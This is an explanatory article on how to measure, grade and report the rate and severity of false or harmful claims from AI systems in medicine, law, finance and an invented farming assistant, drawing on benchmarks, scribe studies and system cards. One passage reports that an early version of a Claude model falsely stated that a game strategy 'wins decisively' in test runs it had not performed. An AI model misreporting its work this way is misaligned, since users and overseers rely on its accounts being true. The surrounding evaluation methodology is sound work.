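| Mild | Symptoms with little or brief loss of function, needing at most minor treatment |
| Moderate | More than minor treatment, a longer hospital stay or lasting harm |
| Severe | Life-saving or other major treatment, a shortened life or major permanent harm |
| Death | The incident probably caused death or brought it forward |

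Lopez and colleagues gave 21 model configurations the flawed reasoning of a simulated clinician, including 246 harmful next steps, and recorded which steps the models repeated. On average, the models repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones, but GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones. A single average over all 246 steps would not show how differently models treat the most dangerous advice.

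The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a similar scale, from no harm to death. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (2023), raters applied it to medical answers from the model Flan-PaLM and judged that 29.7% could lead to harm. The researchers warn that the scale may not be valid for this purpose. It was designed for incidents during care, and physicians often disagree about severity even when they know the circumstances.

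A third scale, the NCC MERP index, grades medication errors from A to I. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* groups the index's categories into circumstances that could cause an error (A), errors without harm (B to D), errors with harm (E to H) and death (I). Category B covers errors that never reached the patient, so the grade depends partly on luck. The neonatologists left out A and B for this reason, and it makes sense to leave them out when grading model claims too.

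Examples for each grade make a scale easier to apply. Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, uses a scale from 0 to 5 on which "stop your insulin" scores 5 and advice to try a saline rinse scores 1. Three judge models agreed fairly well on the severity of dosing advice (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71), but poorly on overconfident statements (0.19) and mentions of high-risk drugs (0.31).

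Doshi also found almost no correlation (−0.07) between severity and hallucination rate in 300 answers to *K-QA* questions. This doesn't show that contradictions and harm are unrelated. The hallucination rate was the share of must-have statements that an answer didn't support, so it includes omissions. The severity score doesn't depend on whether a statement is true, so a correct instruction to stop a drug can score as high as a wrong one.

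The farming experts use three grades. A *minor* contradiction has no lasting effect, a *moderate* one causes the farmer to lose part of the harvest, and a *severe* one could poison someone or destroy most of the crop.

### How well graders agree

In Lopez and colleagues' study, two clinicians graded 114 of the next steps and chose the same WHO class for 78% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. They worked from written definitions and the full case record. People wrote the steps for the study, so this level of agreement may not carry over to model output.

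Agreement on model output is often lower. In *IatroBench* (2026), two physicians used a five-point scale to grade the harm from omissions in 100 answers. They gave the same grade 69% of the time and were within one point 98% of the time. Kappa was 0.33, or 0.58 in a weighted version that counts close grades as partial agreement. Both physicians gave mostly the two lowest grades, which makes agreement by chance likely and lowers kappa.

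In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), two raters agreed on whether an answer was harmful 82.8% of the time, but kappa was 0.22. Nearly all their disagreements involved unintelligible or evasive replies in Hausa to an emergency. One rater looked for harm in what the reply said, and the other considered what would happen to someone who needed urgent guidance and didn't get it. Written instructions on what counts as a consequence could have prevented much of this disagreement.

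In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians who rated chatbots' replies to suicidal users agreed more closely, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. But when they disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the opposite ends of the scale.

Low agreement on harm ratings also occurs outside AI. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports a kappa of 0.21 among Korean nurses who applied the AHRQ scale and attributes it to a lack of training.

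Using models instead of people as graders doesn't remove disagreement about harm. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), two judge models had a kappa of 0.86 on whether answers were accurate but 0.37 on how severe the harm would be.

Disagreement between experts matters most when severe errors are rare. Suppose two experts each grade 12 of the assistant's 128 contradictions as severe, but only 8 contradictions are on both lists. The experts agree on 94% of the contradictions, with a kappa of 0.63, yet the number of severe ones could range from 8 to 16. Requiring both experts to agree gives 8. Taking the more severe grade, as Lopez and colleagues did, gives 16. In this example, a third expert reviews the 8 disputed contradictions and grades 4 as severe, bringing the total to 12.

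Even 12 is a minimum, because it covers only flagged claims. In the earlier audit, experts checked 1,000 of the 7,637 unflagged claims and found four contradictions. If one of the four is severe, the estimate is that the detector missed about eight severe contradictions among all the unflagged claims. If none is severe, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three is still about 23.

### NOHARM: harm from what an answer leaves out

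Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured both harmful recommendations and harmful omissions in medical advice. They built the test as follows:

1. *Cases.* Physicians selected 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect the patients. They also approved 1,000 variants whose altered details should not affect the advice.
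2. *Possible actions.* Eight language models proposed good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Merging similar proposals left 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case.
3. *Ratings.* Three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A doctor should recommend an action that scores 7 or more, so leaving it out is an error of omission. Recommending an action that scores 3 or less is an error of commission. Scores of 1 and 9 mean severe harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 3 and 7 mild.
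4. *Grading.* One model matched the actions in each answer to the list and another reviewed the matches. Their agreement with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was about the same as physicians' agreement with each other (0.78).

In one case, a cancer patient had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently referring the patient to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with preventive drugs and a slower infusion. Wu and colleagues give Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

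The physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. This shows that they agreed on whether to take an action, but not on severity, because ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm. Wu and colleagues partly compensate by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

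The main score is an F1 in which mild, moderate and severe harms have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a case calls for seven actions, and omitting one would cause severe harm, two moderate harm and four mild harm. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that omits only the action with the severe weight covers six of the seven actions, but its weighted recall is 20 ÷ 44, or 45%.

Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them had little effect on the ranking of models. The 24-to-1 ratio between the weights for severe and mild harm is therefore not an estimate of how much worse severe harm is.

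Wu and colleagues' main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error. The clinical search tools made the fewest of these errors. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors.

For comparison, the researchers scored a hypothetical adviser that recommends nothing. Its contradiction rate would be zero, but it had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

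Counting contradictions would therefore miss more than four-fifths of the severe errors in NOHARM, even if every harmful recommendation contradicted a reference fact. Evaluators should grade omissions on the same scale as contradictions. If the farming assistant recommends the right insecticide but leaves out the waiting period before harvest, the people who eat the tomatoes face the same danger as if it had given the wrong period.

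The four-fifths figure depends on how Wu and colleagues define an omission. They treat each answer as a complete plan, and their grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. Many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But there is little reason to rely on that, because in the researchers' trial with 101 doctors, those who consulted GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate recommendations that the model had given them.

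NOHARM can give half credit for an action when an answer names the right drug but a different dose. A tenfold overdose could therefore raise the score, unless NOHARM lists the wrong dose as a separate harmful action. Counting contradictions catches that error, so a medical evaluation needs both measures.

### Putting a price on wrong claims

NOHARM's physicians graded only harm to patients and ignored financial loss. In finance, tax and farming, money is often the main thing at stake, and an evaluator can estimate the expected loss:

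expected loss = number of contradictions × chance that someone acts on one × cost if they do

Suppose a developer releases a new version of the farming assistant, and farmers act on half of the contradictions in each version. The costs and the new version's counts are invented.

| Per 1,000 answers | Cost of each | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | $400 | 12 | 20 |
| Moderate | $50 | 46 | 25 |
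| Minor | $5 | 70 | 45 |
| All contradictions | | 128 | 90 |
| Expected loss | | $3,725 | $4,738 |

The new version makes 30% fewer contradictions, but its expected loss is 27% higher. The 12 severe contradictions account for nearly two-thirds of the old version's loss, but a count this small is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 6 to 21, which alone puts the old version's loss between about $2,500 and $5,500. The difference between the versions could be due to chance.

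Real prices for errors are scarce. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) estimates that a wrong diagnosis costs about $1,000. It multiplies an average malpractice cost of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which the result implies is about one in 500. The estimate covers the cost to the hospital or company that might be sued and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

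Tax errors are easier to price because the law sets the penalties. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) calculates what wrong answers would cost in 100 household tax cases. A taxpayer who overstates the tax loses the overpayment. An understatement counts as "substantial" if it exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the tax due, whichever is larger, so the limit on a $30,000 bill is $5,000. A company that accepts liability for its system's mistakes would have to charge the average cost of errors per return to break even.

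For legal claims, *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a weighted error rate but attaches no sums of money:

weighted error = total weight of the faulty claims ÷ total weight of all claims

If a memo contains a filing deadline with a weight of 10 and nine background claims with a weight of 1 each, and only the deadline is wrong, the weighted error rate is 10 ÷ 19, or 53%. The unweighted rate is 10%.

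*UtilityBench* (2026) sets a separate penalty for answering each question wrongly, based on rankings by language models instead of financial losses. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered more of the answerable questions than GPT-5, but scored lower overall because it also answered more of the questions it should have refused.

Published figures for the cost of wrong farming advice are even harder to find. Agronomists could estimate the cost from crop prices and yield losses, but the evaluator should report poisonings separately because an average would hide them.

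### What a composite safety score can hide

Developers often combine several kinds of error into one safety score. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that check proposed lung cancer treatments. Its 500 synthetic cases include 300 with a planted problem. A system labels each proposal supported, unsupported, lacking information or *partially supported*, meaning the drug is suitable but an oncologist should review the proposal, for example because the patient is very frail.

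The table compares the two systems with the highest scores. MTB-AuditAgent is the researchers' own rule-based program, and the other is GPT-4o, given retrieved evidence and told to verify it. The figures for overconfident proposals are calculated from the published totals.

| Component | Weight | MTB-AuditAgent | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported treatments not approved | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
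| Referring the right cases to an oncologist (F1) | 0.20 | 68.8% | 87.1% |
| Missing information caught | 0.20 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Wrong drug caught | 0.15 | 100% | 100% |
| Unsupported mutation caught | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Overconfident proposal caught | 0.05 | 100% | 50% |
| Safety score | | 92.4 | 90.9 |

The safety score reveals some faults that accuracy doesn't. When Ashrafi and colleagues removed the part of their program that refers cases to an oncologist, the program's accuracy stayed at 91.2%, but its safety score fell from 92.4 to 78.7.

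The score also barely reflects a serious fault in GPT-4o, which correctly labelled only one of the 60 partially supported proposals. Any label except "supported" counts as catching the problem, so rejecting a suitable drug gets the same credit as asking for a review. A system that labelled every proposal unsupported and never referred a case would never approve a treatment, yet it would score 80, higher than four of the eight language model set-ups in the study.

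The order of the top two systems depends on the weights. Both systems score perfectly on false approvals, and moving 0.10 of the weight from that component to referrals puts GPT-4o ahead by 89.6 to 89.3. Redistributing the smallest weight among the other components puts it ahead by 93.1 to 92.0. Ashrafi and colleagues report that changing any weight by 0.05 left the ranking stable, but this is inconsistent with the component values they published.

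Some components also rest on judgements that experts dispute. One is catching missing information, which makes up a fifth of the score. Two oncologists labelled 50 cases, most of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. One oncologist matched all ten of the benchmark's "lacking information" labels, and the other matched only one.

Anyone who publishes a composite score should test whether other reasonable weights change the ranking. It also helps to score a system that rejects everything and one that approves everything. The weights should reflect harm too. *Baichuan-M3*'s weights depend only on whether a claim is refuted or uncertain, so a refuted bottle size counts as much as a refuted dose.

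## Reporting the result where people will rely on it

After correcting the rate and listing the severe contradictions, an evaluator has to present both to people who will act on them. Studies of AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a consultation, show how much the presentation matters. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in medical notes. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found at least one failure in 31.3% of notes. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts sentences and the second counts whole notes, but a hospital that saw only the percentages might think the scribes in the second study were twenty times worse.

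### Two studies of AI-written medical notes

Most of that gap comes from the choice of denominator. The 450 notes in Asgari and colleagues' study contained 191 hallucinated sentences, or 42 per 100 notes. If those sentences had been scattered at random across the notes, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one.

| | Asgari and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | 191 of 12,999 sentences (1.47%) | 177 of 565 notes (31.3%) |
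| Reference | Transcript of the consultation | Transcript of the consultation |
| Faults in the headline | Statements without support in the transcript | Wrong, invented, missing or misplaced information |
| Detector | Two doctors per sentence; a senior clinician settled disagreements | AI models, with clinicians checking a sample |
| 95% interval | None beside the headline | 27.0% to 35.6% |
| Breakdown | Type, severity, section of the note, prompt | Type, severity, product, source of the consultation |
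| Main gaps | Only one model, GPT-4, and 25 consultations | No patient records and no notes written by clinicians |

Neither headline figure is a contradiction rate. In the first study, 56 of the 191 hallucinated sentences were "negations", which reversed something said in the consultation. Counting only these gives a rate of 0.43% of sentences, although some of the other hallucinations may also conflict with the transcript. Of the 618 findings Fox and colleagues counted, 207 were wrong information, 181 were additions, 143 were omissions, and the rest were misplaced or unclassified.

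Both studies also use the transcript as the reference rather than established medical facts. If a doctor states a wrong dose and the scribe records it faithfully, neither study counts it as an error.

Asgari and colleagues' figure of 1.47% pools 18 experiments on the same 25 mock consultations, so it doesn't describe any single system. The experiments included one in which clinicians wrote the notes and one that started from a deliberately faulty note. One unsuccessful method, which extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. The best set-ups produced only a few.

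Treating the sentences as independent would give an interval of about 1.3% to 1.7%, but the real uncertainty is larger because many of the sentences come from the same consultations.

For omissions, the comparison between the studies reverses. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study found 1,712 omitted transcript sentences, or 3.8 per note, whereas Fox and colleagues verified about one omission for every four notes. The studies tested different systems and also used different rules for deciding what a note should contain.

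### How the instructions set the scribes' failure rate

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, looking for a different kind of error in each of the first eleven searches and for any other kind in the last. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Two models then tried to refute each of those 5,898, and a third decided when they disagreed, which left 618 findings.

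Some of these errors were dangerous. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two scribes also recorded physical examination findings for telephone consultations, where no physical examination could have taken place.

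The researchers then repeated the check on 115 notes with a different instruction. The strict instruction told the model to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to, while the lenient one told it to keep any finding that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

| Reviewer | Proposed errors accepted | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
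| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel of models, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row used the same notes and proposed errors, so a vendor could report a rate of 28% or 97% without changing its product. Fox and colleagues don't claim that either figure is the true rate. They publish their prompts and verdicts so that others can apply a different standard.

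Their human checks suggest that the strict count is too low. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The two also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged every one genuine. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree that a suspected error was real.

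The interval of 27.0% to 35.6% reflects only which consultations happened to be in the sample. Fox and colleagues chose the mix, and the rate was 43.4% for recorded British consultations but 18.3% for scenarios they had written with traps for the scribes.

The scribes had no patient records, so they sometimes invented a name, sex or date that a hospital's system might have supplied. Leaving out these invented details lowers the rate to 24.8%.

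The study also can't show whether the scribes are worse than doctors, because no doctor wrote notes on the same consultations. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. A reader who saw only the 31% figure would probably overestimate the added risk.

### Legal and financial tests

The best-known evaluation in law is *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and Yale. They put just over 200 questions to commercial legal research tools and graded the answers by hand, counting an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

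The two tools with the same overall hallucination rate gave very different results. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI and over 40% for Ask Practical Law AI. These tools have changed since the 2024 tests, but incomplete answers still need to be reported separately.

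Newer legal tests measure whether an AI agent can complete a piece of work. According to a reader's list of scores from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026), Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the grading criteria on average on one such test, but met all of them on only 16.91% of tasks. Neither figure shows how many failures were false statements rather than omissions. The Harvey legal test discussed earlier is more useful here because it counts misleading statements separately.

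Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a score of 56.31% (±0.84) on a test of financial analysis. The margin of error is helpful, but the remaining 44% combines wrong and missing answers, so an analyst can't tell how often the model would put a false figure into a report.

*AdversaRiskQA* (Szelestey, Snelders and colleagues, 2026) reports results for health, finance and law separately. Each question includes a false premise introduced by a phrase such as "As we know", and GPT-5-mini judges whether the answer would make a reader realise the premise is false. After the researchers removed meaningless responses, Qwen3 80B had the highest average accuracy, 94.7%.

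That score can't be converted into a contradiction rate of 5.3%, because an answer that ignores the false premise counts as incorrect even if it contains no false statement. The results should also list the removed responses on a separate line, since a tool that returns nothing is no use to a bank.

The finance set contains only 100 questions. If a model got 95 of them right, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 98%. GPT-5 was one of the six models tested, and it also wrote many of the verified facts, which people then checked. A report should disclose such an overlap because it could favour that model.

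### Error rates in system cards

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers GPT-5.2, a model since superseded. According to a summary by the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of claims by the Thinking version were incorrect, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. An AI grader with web access identified the errors, and the prompts resembled real ChatGPT conversations.

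Aigazine describes the improvement as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30% to 40%. The published rates allow four different answers:

| Earlier model | Reduction in incorrect claims | Reduction in responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 47% (from 1.5% to 0.8%) | 34% (from 8.8% to 5.8%) |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 27% (from 1.1% to 0.8%) | 21% (from 7.3% to 5.8%) |

Only one of the four figures is between 30% and 40%. A percentage reduction means little unless the reader knows the starting rate and which earlier model was used for comparison.

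Anthropic's system cards separate wrong answers from abstentions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial guide to the April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on a factual test called 100Q-Hard. The model answered 60.1% of questions correctly, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the other 27.0% wrong. Its error rate is therefore 27% of all questions, 31% of attempted answers, or 68% of responses that were not correct, which is the base Artificial Analysis uses. A buyer has to convert developers' figures to the same base before comparing them.

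Separate figures can also reveal a change that accuracy alone hides. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) reports that the model abstained less on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, so its accuracy rose while its net score fell slightly.

Factual questions don't cover everything a model can get wrong. The same card describes an early version of Mythos 5.1 that rewrote the computer opponent in a game and stated that one strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had not run any tests. Questions about general knowledge would not detect this false statement, which would mislead a user who relied on it.

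Some findings appear in words instead of numbers. In a summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. That is a useful warning, but readers can't judge the risk without knowing how many such cases there were and how many cases were examined.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The remaining 27.9% combines wrong answers and abstentions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that scoreboards based only on accuracy encourage models to guess, so failing to report wrong answers separately may also affect how developers train models.

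Some organisations need results for one field, and an overall score can hide a serious problem there. Claude Fable 5 refuses some questions in sensitive areas of science. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Vals AI initially passed these questions to another Claude model. Counting the refusals as failures instead lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered the score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%. A laboratory choosing a model would need to know how many of its own questions the model refuses.

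### What rules and guidelines require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state the level of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and tools that help judges interpret the law, but doesn't mention advice to farmers. Providers can choose a suitable metric, so an accuracy score that combines contradictions with omissions could satisfy the wording of the requirement.

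The Act originally applied this duty to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Providers need to check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

Rules for AI scribes vary by country. Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review isn't a medical device. In Australia, a scribe is a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation that the clinician didn't state. NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of "errors, omissions and other dysfunctions" and to keep auditing the scribe's notes. This comes closest to requiring a separate rate for contradictions, because it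 lists omissions separately from errors. But it sets no standard for measuring the rate, and the scribe results show that the choice of standard can more than triple it.

Researchers also have voluntary guidelines:

- *TRIPOD-LLM* (2025) is a checklist for reporting studies of language models in healthcare.
- *CHART* (2025) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice. It asks researchers to define a successful answer and to explain how the others fell short.
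- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, in January 2026. A companion report from February, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its expected score on similar new ones.

None of them requires a separate contradiction rate. A researcher could follow *CHART* by describing contradictions among the unsuccessful answers, but could also describe them without giving readers a category to count.

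*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients' safety. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches Asgari and colleagues' per-sentence rate, so part of the range may come from the use of different denominators.

Evaluators therefore can't rely on a rule or checklist to decide what to publish, but they can meet the existing requirements and add the contradiction rate as a separate line.

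### A one-page report for the farming assistant

The invented assistant's results fit on one page. The example now also includes the questions the assistant declined, the split by topic and the details of the reference.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System tested | Farming assistant, version 3.1, normal settings, August 2026 |
| Questions | 1,060 from farmers in Bihar: 1,000 answered, 60 declined (5.7%) |
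| **Severe contradictions** | **At least 12 in 1,000 answers (1.2%; 95% interval 0.6% to 2.1% if each falls in a different answer)** |
| Other confirmed contradictions | 46 moderate, 70 minor |
| **Corrected contradiction rate** | **2.0% of claims (95% interval 0.5% to 3.5%)** |
| Raw rate | 363 of 8,000 claims flagged (4.5%) |
| Answers with a flag | 310 of 1,000 (31%), including false alarms |
| Unverifiable claims | 2,000 of 8,000 (25%) |
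| Reference facts covered | 4,500 of 9,000 (50%) |
| Severe contradictions by topic | Pesticides: 12 in 600 answers. Fertilisers: none in 400 |
| Reference | Version 1.2, frozen July 1, 2026; product labels and the 2025 state handbook |
| Detector | Model name, version and prompt; sensitivity 0.80 (160 of 200), specificity 0.97 (970 of 1,000) |
| Audit | Experts confirmed 128 of 363 flags and found 4 contradictions in 1,000 unflagged claims |
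| Not tested | Other states, other languages, questions with photographs |

The 12 severe contradictions go directly below the table, in words:

- Five gave too short a wait between spraying and harvest, such as 3 days for tomatoes when the label requires 14.
- Four recommended ten times the correct dose of an insecticide.
- Two recommended a herbicide that would kill the farmer's own crop.
- One told workers that they could return to a sprayed field after an hour, when the label requires a full day.

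This list is more useful to the farmer than the rate, because they can compare the dose and the waiting period with the label. Fox and colleagues similarly advise doctors to check the parts of a note where serious failures were common, such as allergies, medication and examinations, and any plan that the scribe may have recorded as already carried out. In one note, the scribe recorded that a patient had had an ECG, a heart test, which the clinic had not yet booked.

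Three lines in the table need an explanation beside them.

The 31% is the share of answers with a flag, and most flags were false alarms. The assistant made about 160 real contradictions in total, so at most 16% of its answers can contain one. Quoting 31% as the share of answers with wrong advice would make the problem look roughly twice as large as it is.

The audit supports a narrower interval for the corrected rate, 1.7% to 2.6%. The table gives the wider interval from the correction formula because, in this example, the evaluator chose that method before the test. Switching to the narrower interval would mean choosing the method after seeing the results. The report can still mention the audit's estimate, which agrees with the main figure.

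The overall rate of 1.2% is too low for readers interested in pesticides. All 12 severe contradictions were in pesticide answers, where the rate is 2.0% (1.0% to 3.5%). None were found in the 400 fertiliser answers, but the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.7%.

The table says "at least 12" because the interval of 0.6% to 2.1% doesn't account for severe contradictions that the detector missed.

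### Signs of a misleading report

An accuracy percentage is unclear if the report doesn't state what it is a share of. For example, "the assistant is 95.5% accurate" might mean that 95.5% of its claims had no flag, even though a quarter of the claims are unverifiable. Readers then have to work this out from the published counts, which is possible for *K-QA* but not for DG-EVAL's pesticide results.

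A percentage reported without counts can make a difference of one sentence look like a real improvement. Asgari and colleagues describe a 25% reduction in hallucinations between two versions of a prompt, but they also give the counts, which fell from four to three in 25 notes. The same change reduced major omissions from 61 to zero. That is much stronger evidence of progress, although zero in 25 notes is still compatible with a major omission in about one note in ten.

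Fiedler notes that publishing an AI judge's grades without correction or confidence intervals has become common. For the farming assistant, this would mean publishing 4.5% instead of 2.0%. Using a panel of models doesn't replace auditing the judge. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker to Fox and colleagues' strict reviewer changed the share of accepted errors by only one percentage point.

**An average can hide severe cases.** The 12 severe contradictions are 0.15% of the assistant's claims. A developer could truthfully advertise that 99.85% of claims contained no known severe contradiction, but a farmer would learn more from "at least 12 severe contradictions in 1,000 answers". The opposite problem occurs when a score leaves out minor faults and readers aren't told. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant information in its notes, but counted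 missing information as a fault only if it was major or critical.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best set-ups made fewer errors than people do, but the comparison is unequal. One of these set-ups had one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. The figure for people, from an earlier study, is one error and four omissions per note, and isn't limited to major ones. With minor omissions included, the AI notes had 3.4 omissions each, much closer to the human figure. The two studies also used different reviewers, so the remaining gap could come from differences in their standards.

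Before buying a system, an organisation can ask the vendor for the prompts, model versions and verdicts behind the reported error rate. It can also repeat the test on its own material. Checking all 565 notes cost Fox and colleagues about $530 in model calls, not counting the time needed to produce the notes. They warn that a test on about 115 notes gives only a rough estimate and can't distinguish between two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

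### What belongs in the first two sentences

Many people who rely on a report won't read a full page. An official may read only the summary, and a farmer may see only a line in the app. Even these short versions need more than one percentage, because a single figure would leave out either the severe cases or the overall rate.

For the farming assistant, the first two sentences could be:

> In 1,000 answers, the assistant gave at least 12 pieces of wrong advice that could poison someone or destroy most of a crop, such as harvesting tomatoes 3 days after spraying instead of 14. About 2% of its claims contradicted product labels or the state handbook (95% interval 0.5% to 3.5%), and another 25% could not be checked against either source.

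The first sentence gives the count, the base and an example of the harm. The second gives the corrected rate, its uncertainty and the reference, and keeps the unverifiable claims separate. The detector, the audit and the raw rate can go in the table, where a specialist will look for them.

In the app, the warning needs to appear next to the advice it concerns. When the assistant recommends a pesticide, a line below the dose could read: "Check the label for the dose and the wait before harvest. This assistant has made dangerous errors on both."
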